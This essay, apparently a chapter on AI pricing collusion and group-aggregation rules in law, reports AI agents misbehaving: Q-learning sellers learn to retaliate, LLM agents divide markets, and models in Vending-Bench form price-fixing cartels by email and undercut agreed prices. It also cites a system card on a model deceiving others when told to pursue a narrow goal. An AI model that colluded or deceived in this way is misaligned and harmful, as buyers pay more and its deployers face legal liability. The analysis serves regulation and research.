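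The law therefore treats communication as the sign of coordination. In effect, it assumes that sellers who don't communicate are close enough to independent. This assumption is fairly reasonable for people. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a review of laboratory studies in which two sellers often kept prices high without an agreement, three rarely did, and four or more almost never did, though some later studies found more collusion of this kind. The assumption is weaker for programs that learn to set prices by themselves.

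### How prices can stay high without a message

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Every morning, each owner chooses a high or a low price and can read the other's sign. The table shows one station's daily profit.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
| Station charges high | $1,000 | $200 |
| Station charges low | $1,600 | $600 |

On any single day, a station earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. If the stations compete only once, each charges the low price and earns $600.

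But the stations compete every day. Suppose that after either one cuts its price, both charge the low price for the next two days and then return to the high price. The station that cuts earns an extra $600 on the first day, then loses $400 a day for two days because it earns $600 instead of $1,000. It loses $200 overall, so neither owner cuts, and both keep earning $1,000 a day. If the low prices lasted only one day, the station that cut would gain $200.

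Each owner needs only to see the other's price, remember it and care about the next few days, so neither has to send a message. Software strengthens the effect because it responds faster. If the rival's program detects a price cut within an hour, the cut brings in an extra $25 instead of $600, while two days of low prices still cost $800.

The arithmetic shows that high prices can last, but not that sellers will reach them. Low prices every day are just as stable, so experiments are needed to find out which of the two a pair of learning programs reaches.

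### Sellers that learned to retaliate

Calvano and colleagues used Q-learning, the same trial-and-error method used for the investors that rushed to withdraw from a sound fund, but their programs also counted the later profits each choice might bring. In the basic version, two programs sold slightly different products that cost 1 to make. Each chose from 15 prices and knew only what both had charged in the previous turn. If each had chosen the best price for the current turn alone, they would have charged about 1.47. A monopolist would have charged about 1.9.

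The researchers measured how far profits rose from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit)/(monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Across 10,000 combinations of settings, the average gain was between 70% and 90%. For the combination examined most closely, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, so Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single turn. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program responded with a price of about 1.54, whatever the size of the cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven turns. The cut reduced the cutter's long-run profit in more than 95% of cases, typically by 3% to 4%. After a small cut, both programs went lower still on the next turn, which is consistent with retaliation but not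 with a simple drift back to the old price. When the programs couldn't remember past prices, and so couldn't retaliate, most of the gain from high prices disappeared.

With middling settings, the programs needed about 850,000 turns to settle. That would take more than 2,300 years for a shop that changed its price once a day, and about 19 months for one that changed it every minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, and a company could train its program in a simulation first. But a program trained against a simulated rival might not do as well against a real one.

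### Traders that held back

Unlike petrol station owners, who can see each other's posted prices, traders in a securities market can't see who placed which order. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) tested whether Q-learning programs could collude without that information. In its simulated market, a few programs are given the value an asset will have at the end of each turn. If they buy heavily when it is cheap, they push up the price and reduce their own profit on each unit. They would earn more in total if they all bought less, but any one of them could gain at the others' expense by buying more. The market also has noise traders, whose orders have nothing to do with the asset's value, and investors who pay no attention to news about it.

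The programs learned to hold back in two ways. The first arose when there was little noise and plenty of investors ignored news, so the price revealed fairly well whether somebody had traded heavily. The programs then traded lightly if the price had moved only moderately in the previous turn, and heavily if it had moved a lot. Dou and colleagues call this a price-trigger strategy. It works like the petrol stations' two days of low prices, except that the programs respond to the market price instead of a sign.

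When there is a lot of noise, traders can learn too little from the price for that strategy to work, even if they are perfectly rational. The programs traded lightly anyway, because of a learning bias much like the hot stove effect that made the fund investors redeem. If noise traders happen to push the price the wrong way, a heavy trade loses a lot, and the program rarely tries one again. A lucky win distorts the program's estimate for less time, because the program keeps trading heavily until ordinary results correct it. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, or collusion through "artificial stupidity". Anand and colleagues point out that colluding programs gain, whereas the fund investors harmed themselves.

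Both mechanisms left the market less liquid and its prices less informative. More noise weakens price-trigger collusion but strengthens over-pruning. In a presentation for the European Central Bank's annual forum, Goldstein (2026) described later simulations in which programs that plan ahead bought together to create a bubble and then sold together, causing something like a crash.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected to the word "collusion" because the paper by Dou and colleagues rules out any agreement, communication or intent. This is fair as a point about the law, and Dou and colleagues themselves write that the behaviour falls outside existing enforcement. But the investors on the other side of the trades lose the same amount whatever the behaviour is called.

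### Collusion or a failure to learn

Economists usually reserve "collusion" for high prices that sellers sustain by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts. By that definition, over-pruning may not count. Calvano and colleagues describe an earlier study in which programs with no memory and no concern for future profits held back production even more than far-sighted programs did. The programs without memory could not have been retaliating, so they had probably learned badly.

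The distinction affects how long the problem would last. Calvano and colleagues argue that companies would quickly drop a program that set prices badly, whereas a program that had learned to retaliate would be hard to improve on. In an earlier version of their paper, Dou and colleagues argue that bad learning could last too, because a trader who adopted a better program would prompt the others to do the same, until nobody made much profit. But the first trader to switch would profit until the others followed, and the temptation of that kind of short-term gain breaks up many human cartels.

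The right remedy also depends on the cause. A ban on retaliation would do nothing about over-pruning, and better learning methods might fix over-pruning but make retaliation more effective.

### Language models that divide a market

Language models do not need the long training because they can set prices from plain instructions on the first day. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) gives this as a main reason researchers turned to them. In Anthropic's pricing game, described earlier, agents that could not communicate directly matched prices to the penny.

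Other experiments use Cournot competition, a model in which companies choose how much to make rather than what to charge, and the price falls as total output rises. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) placed pairs of agents in a Cournot market with two products. The agents could see past output, prices and profits but could not exchange messages. Two companies can collude in such a market by taking one product each.

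The researchers compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. In the first, the agents had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions included a written ban on colluding and dividing the market. In the third, a separate program monitored output and market shares and could issue warnings, fine a company 35% to 100% of its profit for the round, or suspend it from the market.

| Rules | Strong or severe market division | Severe market division |
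|---|---|---|
| None | 71% of runs | 50% of runs |
| Written ban | 69% | 44% |
| Enforced penalties | 24% | 6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference, and pairs of GPT-5 Mini agents divided the market more with the ban than without it. The penalties reduced market division in all six pairings of models. A penalty deters collusion, even by agents with no inclination to obey the rules, if its size multiplied by the chance of incurring it is at least as large as the extra profit from colluding. If collusion adds $100 a round and the chance of a penalty is one in four, the penalty has to be at least $400.

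The result is weaker evidence about prices. The program that imposed the penalties used much the same measures as the researchers did to score the runs, and those measures track who makes which product, not what buyers pay. Companies can divide a market without raising prices. The experiment builds on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), in which the price of each product was 100 minus half that product's total output, and each company could make one product for 40 and the other for 50. Companies acting independently would make about 47 units of their cheaper product and 27 of the other, at a price of about 63. With a perfectly divided market, each would make 60 units of one product, at a price of 70. But according to Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the agents in that study often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. By the same formula, the price was then about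 57.5, so buyers paid less than if the companies had acted independently.

### Cartels by email

Some AI agents collude by explicit agreement. Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the company Andon Labs, has several models run competing vending machines at the same location and lets them email one another. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a price-fixing cartel. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models in its Arena test to initiate price collusion, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations.

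These cartels were not always stable. In a July 2026 round, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to two rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechFeed reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. One round is not enough to show that the undercutting put it ahead.

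Anthropic links this behaviour to the instructions. Its system card for Opus 4.6 says the model was more willing to manipulate or deceive others in a multi-agent test where it was explicitly told to pursue a narrow goal single-mindedly. This is a reason not to expect the same behaviour in every setting, but many shop owners would tell a pricing agent something close to "make as much money as you can".

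Existing law covers these cartels more clearly than it covers the sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study, because these agents reached an agreement and left a written record of it. A court would still have to decide whether an agent's agreement binds the company that deployed it.

### How much depends on the set-up

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that most experiments use nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Real sellers differ in their costs, their software and how far ahead they plan. The evidence is mixed on whether such differences prevent collusion. Calvano and colleagues found that unequal costs reduced the profit gain only modestly, from 85% to 71% when one seller's costs were a quarter of the other's. In the Cournot experiment, pairs of different models divided the market about as much as pairs of the same model.

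The learning method makes a larger difference. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, simulated markets in which all buyers go to the cheaper of two sellers. They paired seven standard learning methods, not including Q-learning, in every combination. After ten million turns, prices were near the competitive level in 25 of the 28 pairings. One method, UCB, kept prices close to the maximum when it played against itself. It learns only from its own profits, not from the rival's price, so retaliation probably doesn't explain the high prices.

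With language models, the outcome depended on how the researchers connected them to the market. Agents that saw the full price history, including the rival's prices, and named one price each turn could keep prices high against copies of themselves. Agents that saw a summary, and updated the odds of charging each price only every 25 turns, moved towards the competitive price. When different kinds of agent met, one sometimes set a high price and the other regularly undercut it slightly, so both prices stayed well above cost.

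Sellers may not need learning programs to raise prices. *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Simple Rule-Based Pricing*, by Wang, Huang and colleagues, reports that simple pricing rules can raise them in markets with up to five sellers, where collusion among learning programs typically fails.

### Evidence from petrol stations

The best-known field study concerns German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Assad, Clark and colleagues found that stations' profit margins rose after they adopted the software, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted it. Software that merely predicted demand better should also have helped stations with no competitors, so this pattern suggests competition had weakened.

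The researchers did not know which stations had bought the software. They inferred it from sudden changes in how a station set its prices, such as in how often it changed them, so they probably misclassified some stations. Stations also chose when to adopt the software, perhaps in response to local conditions that affected margins anyway, and the researchers had to correct for this statistically. Even if the effect is real, the researchers can't tell from margins whether the programs had learned to retaliate, had learned badly or followed rules that their makers had written.

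### Rules on shared pricing software

Lawmakers and courts have made the most progress on cases where competitors use the same software. If several landlords give one company their private data and follow its advice on rents, a prosecutor can argue that the company links them in a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, even if the landlords never talk to each other.

That is the argument against RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage* (2026), the federal government and several states allege that landlords gave RealPage private data on their rents, discounts and upcoming vacancies. The plaintiffs say RealPage used the data to suggest rents to competing landlords and pressed them to accept its suggestions automatically.

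In November 2025, the Justice Department announced a settlement that bars RealPage's software from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. Any private data the company uses to train its models must be at least a year old. According to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, RealPage argued that the settlement also resolved the states' claims, and the states disagreed. Around the start of October 2026, a court refused to dismiss the case. One landlord, LivCor, has agreed to pay $7 million and to stop using other landlords' private data to set rents. In a separate case brought by renters, a federal court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Neither a settlement nor a refusal to dismiss decides whether using shared software amounts to an illegal agreement.

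Some states have passed laws instead of waiting for the courts. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the algorithm's recommended price. New York went further in 2025 and banned landlords from setting rents with software that performs this coordinating role. A federal judge in Manhattan has blocked the New York law for now, finding RealPage "marginally" likely to show that the law restricts protected speech, according to Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law*. The state has asked the court to reconsider.

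In 2016, the EU's Court of Justice considered a case in which Eturas, a Lithuanian booking system shared by travel agencies, had sent them a message announcing a cap on online discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they had, for example, publicly distanced themselves from it.

All these rules apply only when something links the sellers, such as a common supplier, pooled private data or a message. Two landlords who each run their own language model and read only public listings have no such link, even if both models come from the same company and respond alike. Dou and colleagues suggest that traders who rely on similar underlying models may in effect form a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, but no rule described here would apply to them merely for choosing the same model. A legislature could treat such sellers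 as a single seller, as some market rules add up the holdings of linked traders.

### Testing outcomes or programs

Another approach is to look at prices instead of searching for a link. An authority could estimate what competitive sellers would charge and investigate markets where prices stay well above that. It would need to know the sellers' costs and how buyers respond to prices. Researchers choose both in a simulation, but an authority would have to estimate them, often from data the sellers supply.

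Authorities could also test the programs. In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed prohibiting pricing programs with features that sustain collusive prices. An examiner could repeat Calvano and colleagues' experiment by feeding a program a rival's price cut and recording its response. The examiner would not need evidence of an agreement and could run the test before the program set any real prices.

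But testing one program is a per-agent check, and high prices can depend on the combination of programs. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an auditor has to examine how the seller deploys the model, as well as the model and its instructions. Their results suggest that the auditor would also need to test the program against its likely rivals. A program that keeps learning may behave differently a month after it passes the test.

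### Punishing ordinary price-following

Competing sellers also follow each other's prices. If the wholesale price of petrol rises by five cents, every station on a road may raise its price by about five cents on the same day. If one station then cuts its price, the others may match it to keep their customers. A program that only compares prices can flag both patterns as collusion, because the shared cost makes prices rise together and matching a cut resembles retaliation against the station that made it.

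Suppose an authority screens 1,000 local petrol markets, and pricing programs have learned to collude in 50 of them. If the screen detects 90% of the collusive markets and wrongly flags 10% of the others, it flags 45 collusive markets and 95 competitive ones. About two-thirds of the flagged markets would therefore be competitive.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their program's thresholds to avoid discouraging competition, and accepted that it would miss some collusion in the early rounds. An authority could also use a screen only to choose which markets to investigate, and require further evidence, such as a test of the sellers' programs, before imposing a fine. If it fined stations based on the screen alone, their owners might stop matching price cuts, and drivers would pay more.

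## Rules that count several actors as one

A legislature that treated sellers with similar pricing programs as a single seller would extend an old technique. American regulators already add up the positions of linked futures traders, the holdings of shareholders who act together, and the cash deposits made for one person. Air traffic controllers handle aircraft flying in formation as one aircraft. Each rule starts with a limit or duty for one actor and adds a test for who else counts as part of that actor.

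The test for whether traders count as one can by itself decide whether they have broken a limit. Suppose three traders each hold 40% of what the law allows one trader. All three comply if they are unconnected, but if they count as one, the same holdings add up to 120% of the limit and break it.

| Rule | Threshold | Link that makes a group | Who has to show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Futures position limits | Set for each commodity | Control of trading, 10% ownership, or an agreement | The regulator, but a 10% owner who claims independence must meet set conditions |
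| Shareholder disclosure | More than 5% of a class of shares | Acting together to buy, hold or sell | Whoever alleges a group |
| Cash reports | More than $10,000 in a day | Transactions by or for the same person | The bank, from what it knows |
| Formation flight | Usual spacing plus 1 mile | Prior arrangement between the pilots | The pilots declare it |

### Futures traders

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many contracts one trader may hold in certain commodities, so that nobody can dominate the market as delivery approaches. For corn, the limit in the delivery month is 1,200 contracts, or 6 million bushels. Three traders who each hold 40% of the limit, or 480 contracts, together hold 1,440, which is 240 more than the limit for one trader.

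Under the CFTC's rule, a trader must count the positions in every account whose trading it controls or in which it owns at least 10%, as well as those of anyone with whom it acts under an express or implied agreement. On its *Position Limits* page, CME Group, the largest American futures exchange company, gives the same control and ownership tests for its own limits.

A stake in another trader raises only the owner's count. If the first trader owns a tenth of each of the other two, it must count all of their contracts, not just a tenth, so its total is 1,440 and it is over the limit. The other two own nothing in the first, so each still counts 480. But if the three act under an agreement, the rule treats them as one person and all three are over the limit.

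The CFTC has to prove an agreement, which may have left little evidence. Ownership is usually documented in company records, so the dispute is over whether an owner qualifies for an exemption. An owner can have the positions counted separately if, among other conditions, neither business knows the other's trading decisions, they share no staff who make those decisions, and they use separately developed and independent trading systems. According to a CFTC staff letter, the regulation also requires a notice and a senior officer's certification that the conditions are met. The National Law Review reports that the same letter suspended the requirement for some traders to file that notice in advance.

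One provision seems at first to cover programs that trade alike. According to Willkie's *CFTC Finalizes Position Aggregation Rules* (2016), traders must add up their share of all positions in accounts with "substantially identical trading strategies", however small that share is. Suppose an investor owns 9% of each of ten funds that make the same trades and hold 1,000 contracts each. The 10% ownership test would count none of those contracts toward the investor's total, but this provision counts 900.

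The investor's stake connects the ten funds, though. As the law firm Sidley explains, the provision applies to a person who holds or controls trading in more than one account. It doesn't cover strangers who arrive at the same strategy. In 2019, CFTC staff also extended relief that confines the provision to people who deliberately use several accounts to get around the limits.

### Shareholders and depositors

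Section 13(d) of the Securities Exchange Act requires anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of a listed company's voting shares to disclose it publicly, normally within five business days. If several people act together to acquire, hold or dispose of the shares, the law treats them as one person. Three investors with 2% each are again at 40% of the threshold individually, but if they act together, they hold 6%, or 120% of the threshold. The group may cross the threshold, but it must disclose who its members are and what they intend.

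Whoever alleges a group, usually the regulator or the company, has to prove it. Courts accept circumstantial evidence of an informal agreement, but similar behaviour alone is not enough. In *Hallwood v. Gotham* (2002), a federal appeals court upheld a finding that several investors in one business had not formed a group, although they had bought at similar times and discussed the investment with each other. The Securities and Exchange Commission's 2023 guidance is similar. Shareholders don't form a group merely by exchanging views, but an investor who tips off others about a coming disclosure, so that they will buy before it, may form one with those who do.

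The rule on cash applies even if the people making the transactions have no agreement with each other. A bank has to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the US Treasury, and it must treat several transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a business day. If three employees each deposit $4,000 for the same shop owner at different branches on the same day, the bank reports $12,000, even if the employees don't know about each other. The bank would report nothing if the three deposits were for unrelated owners.

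The rule's weakness is that it depends on what the bank knows. If the employees go to three different banks, each bank sees $4,000 and none has to report. A separate law makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid a report, but a prosecutor has to prove that purpose.

Under Treasury guidance from 2012, banks should also presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent, even if they have the same owner. A bank should add up their cash only if it finds that they don't operate separately, for instance because they share staff and premises or pay each other's bills. The CFTC presumes the opposite. The difference makes some sense, since a bank teller knows much less about a customer's other companies than a trader knows about its own.

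### Aircraft in formation

The other three rules leave a group worse off, so its members have a reason to hide that they are linked. Pilots, by contrast, gain from declaring a formation, because it lets them fly much closer together than controllers would otherwise allow.

Controllers normally keep aircraft on radar 3 miles apart near an airport and 5 miles apart elsewhere. Four aircraft in a line, each 5 miles behind the next, take up 15 miles. In a standard formation, every pilot stays within a mile of the leader horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Under Federal Aviation Administration rules, controllers treat the formation as a single aircraft, and its pilots are responsible for the spacing inside it.

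In exchange, controllers add a mile to the separation between a formation and any other aircraft, because a wingman may be a mile nearer to that aircraft than the leader is. They add two miles between two formations. If a formation spreads out further than the standard allows, they measure separation from its outer edge.

Aircraft are a formation only if their pilots have arranged it beforehand. Two aircraft that happen to be half a mile apart are not a formation, and the controller has to separate them. Many platoon statutes work similarly, relaxing the spacing rules inside a coordinated group and placing conditions on the group as a whole. This approach addresses both ways a rule for separate actors can fail, by permitting safe coordination and by protecting outsiders from a group that takes up more space than its leader.

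### Four companies in the Indian market

An Indian case against the American trading firm Jane Street shows how a regulator can use a test of this kind. On July 3, 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, issued an interim order accusing four Jane Street companies of manipulating share indices. It barred them from the market and ordered them to deposit 48.4 billion rupees, about $500 million, in alleged unlawful gains. India's National Stock Exchange (NSE) reproduced the order in a circular, *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025).

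Most of the allegations concern an index of twelve bank stocks. Many people trade options on this index, contracts that pay out according to its level, without trading the stocks. On January 17, 2024, turnover in the options was 353 times turnover in the stocks, after adjusting for the exposure each option carried. A trader could therefore move the index by trading the stocks and profit in the much larger options market.

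SEBI alleges that the companies did this on 15 days. They bought the stocks and related futures in the morning, which supported the index, while taking much larger positions in options that would gain if the index fell. Later in the day they sold the stocks and futures. SEBI alleges that on three further days they traded heavily towards the close to move the index level that determined the options' payout. Over those 18 days, they lost 2 billion rupees on the stocks and futures and made 44.7 billion on the options. The order also covers three days in May 2025 that involved a second index.

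SEBI treated the four companies as one group because they had the same ultimate owner, had answered its questions jointly and had opened accounts with email addresses at the same domain. The firm's letters also indicated that its companies in India acted together under senior staff abroad. SEBI did not need to show that the four had agreed on anything.

Treating the companies as a group mattered partly because one rule applied to only some of them. Foreign investors in India may not buy and sell the same shares within a day. This ban covered two of the companies but not a third, which was incorporated in India. According to the order, the Indian company made the same-day share trades and lost money on them, while the foreign companies held large positions in futures and options. This appeared to let the group get around the ban without any member breaking it.

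However, the Indian company's accounts alone would have given an examiner some reason to ask questions. From January 2023 to March 2025, the company lost 2.9 billion rupees on shares but made 43.9 billion on index options. The group's combined record was still better evidence.

Jane Street denies manipulation. Business Standard reported that the firm, in a letter to staff, called the accusation "fundamentally mistaken" and described its trading as "basic index arbitrage", or profiting from gaps between the price of an index and the prices of its stocks. Deccan Chronicle's *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (2026) reports that the firm's lawyer told India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that the index stocks rose and fell regardless of its trading, and sometimes rose while it was selling.

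The firm also says that earlier surveillance reports by the exchange and by SEBI's own staff found no manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*). Those reports covered trading up to April 2024, so the argument, if correct, applies to 12 of the 21 days in SEBI's order.

These defences concern how the group's trades affected prices and why it made them, not whether the four companies belong together. SEBI inferred the group's purpose from the pattern of trading, "by preponderance of probability", and called its conclusions provisional. A test of ownership or control can settle whose trades to add up, but someone still has to judge whether the combined trades did harm.

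No tribunal has ruled on that. SEBI lifted the ban after Jane Street deposited the money, but by October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India. Its appeal asks for more documents and does not challenge the interim order, according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking ‘absurd’ amount of data* (2026). SEBI's lawyer told the tribunal that the investigation was continuing and that the firm had not yet replied to the order.

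The documents include the names of the traders on the other side of Jane Street's deals. Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reports that SEBI considers the names irrelevant because it doesn't allege collusion with those traders. On October 21, 2026, the tribunal finished hearing arguments about access to the documents and reserved its decision.

SEBI has since pursued a smaller case of the same type. *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that two related companies allegedly alternated futures trades to distort the prices of less-traded stocks and profit from options.

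### Which AI agents these tests would group

The company with fifty purchasing agents is an easy case. It owns and controls all of them, and they all buy on its behalf, so three of the links in these rules apply. If the agents traded corn futures, their contracts would count together as the company's position. Dividing the agents among subsidiaries would not change this under rules that test for ownership or control. The law can hold the company to a single limit, but the company still needs something like the shared ledger to keep its agents' total within that limit.

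Agents that one business runs for many clients are harder to classify. If the business decides what to trade, it controls the trading in every client's account, even though the clients own the money. If each client writes its own instructions and the business only supplies the software, it is doubtful that the business controls the trading. Many services will fall between these cases, with standard instructions that clients can change but seldom do.

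If agents with different owners make a deal, a regulator could allege an agreement, which competition law requires for price-fixing. But the rules on futures and shares refer to what "persons" agree or do together, so it is unclear, as with the vending-machine cartels, whether an agent's deal binds its owner.

Now suppose three unrelated companies each let an agent trade corn futures, and all three agents run on the same model. A government report predicts a poor harvest. Each agent reads it, reaches the same conclusion and buys 480 contracts within a minute. Together they hold 1,440, which affects the market as much as one trader going 20% over the limit. Yet the agents have different owners, nobody directs all three, and they agreed on nothing beforehand.

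The model's developer doesn't control the trading in the usual sense, because it doesn't choose the trades, may not know that they took place, and has no stake in them. A regulator might still argue that it does, since its training of the model shaped all three decisions. None of the four rules clearly groups the three companies.

Similarity does count in one case, when a trader owns 10% or more of a business and wants to keep its positions separate from that business's. The trader has to show that the two use separately developed and independent trading systems. If both let copies of one model choose their trades, the regulator could reasonably doubt that the systems are independent, although the rule doesn't say how different two sets of instructions must be. The shared model is then evidence against the independence of traders already linked by ownership, rather than the link itself.

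### Tracing an agent to someone responsible

Tests of ownership work only if someone can identify the owner. A futures broker knows its customers, but a supplier that receives a thousand orders over the internet may not know whether they come from a thousand companies or one. Reid and colleagues list agent identity standards among the gaps in the infrastructure needed to control multi-agent systems.

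Researchers have proposed several ways to fill this gap. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of a system an identifier that others can use to look up information such as its past incidents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed credentials that show which person authorised an agent and what it may do. If an agent had to pass its credential on to any helper it started, a supplier could count both against one limit, and a fleet could no longer gain capacity by adding agents.

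A third proposal is meant to count people without identifying them. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a credential that an issuer gives to each person only once. Holders can prove to a website that they have one without revealing who they are. Each website sees a different pseudonym, so two websites can't find out that they share a customer by comparing pseudonyms.

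This would let a website limit each person to, say, ten agents, which would solve much of the problem of one user with many identities, although a person with credentials from three issuers could still have thirty. But the feature that protects privacy also prevents services from adding up one person's use across all of them. A buyer could use 40% of an overall limit at each of three suppliers, reach 120%, and appear to be three different people. The cash rule has the same gap when a depositor uses three banks.

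An identifier that stays the same everywhere would close the gap but greatly reduce privacy. If one person's agents order medicine, book travel and read political news under a single identifier, anyone who collects the records can build a detailed picture of that person's life. One compromise is an identifier that works like a car's number plate. Other drivers see only the number, and an official registry connects it to a name when the law allows. The registry could add up activity across services only if it received their records, and a leak could expose everyone's agents at once. Tracking would also remain possible without names, as a network of cameras can follow a car by its plate.

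Identifiers also don't help with agents that have none or use somebody else's. In the British test described earlier, agents used accounts that other agents had created. A stolen credential would lead an investigator to the victim. To make identifiers useful, services would have to refuse or restrict agents without them, which would also shut out people who have good reasons to remain anonymous.

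Even perfect tracing would not solve the corn example, because it would correctly lead to three unrelated companies. An identifier could also record which model an agent runs on. This might help an exchange investigate a burst of orders from agents running on the same model, but the label does not reliably predict behaviour. In the simulated fund, thirty copies of one model disagreed about whether to redeem. Models from different companies also often make the same mistakes. Publishing the label would also let an attacker see which agents a particular trick is likely to fool.

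### When actors merely resemble each other

A rule that grouped agents by behaviour would cover the corn example, but it would also cover many innocent traders, because strangers using good judgment often act alike. If the three companies counted as one, each could hold 400 contracts instead of 480. If thirty companies reacted alike to the same report, each could hold 40. A company's limit would then depend on how many strangers had reached the same conclusion, which it can't know when it places the order.

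Companies would also try to look different from one another. The easiest way is to add random variation to an agent's orders, which changes its record more than its effect on the market. Companies could also choose a less common model, even though it gives worse answers. A company that really controlled several traders could use the same methods, so the rule might be hardest on companies that had nothing to hide and took no precautions.

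The harm from a mistaken grouping depends on what the rule requires. Under a position limit, the trader has to give up contracts. Under the shareholder and cash rules, somebody has to file a report, which takes time and reveals some private information but doesn't stop the transaction. Futures exchanges also set accountability levels. A trader above one has to answer the exchange's questions and may have to stop adding to its position. Similar behavior is strong enough evidence to justify asking such questions. A regulator that saw thirty accounts buy in the same minute could ask each owner which model it used and what the agent was responding to, without first accusing them of acting together.

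An operator can sometimes avoid deciding which agents count as one actor by limiting the total activity of all agents. A supplier that caps the number of orders it accepts for a part each day doesn't have to know who owns the agents or why they acted alike, but it still has to decide whose orders to refuse. Inside one company, a manager can rank the agents' orders by their value to the business, but unrelated companies have no common manager to rank theirs.
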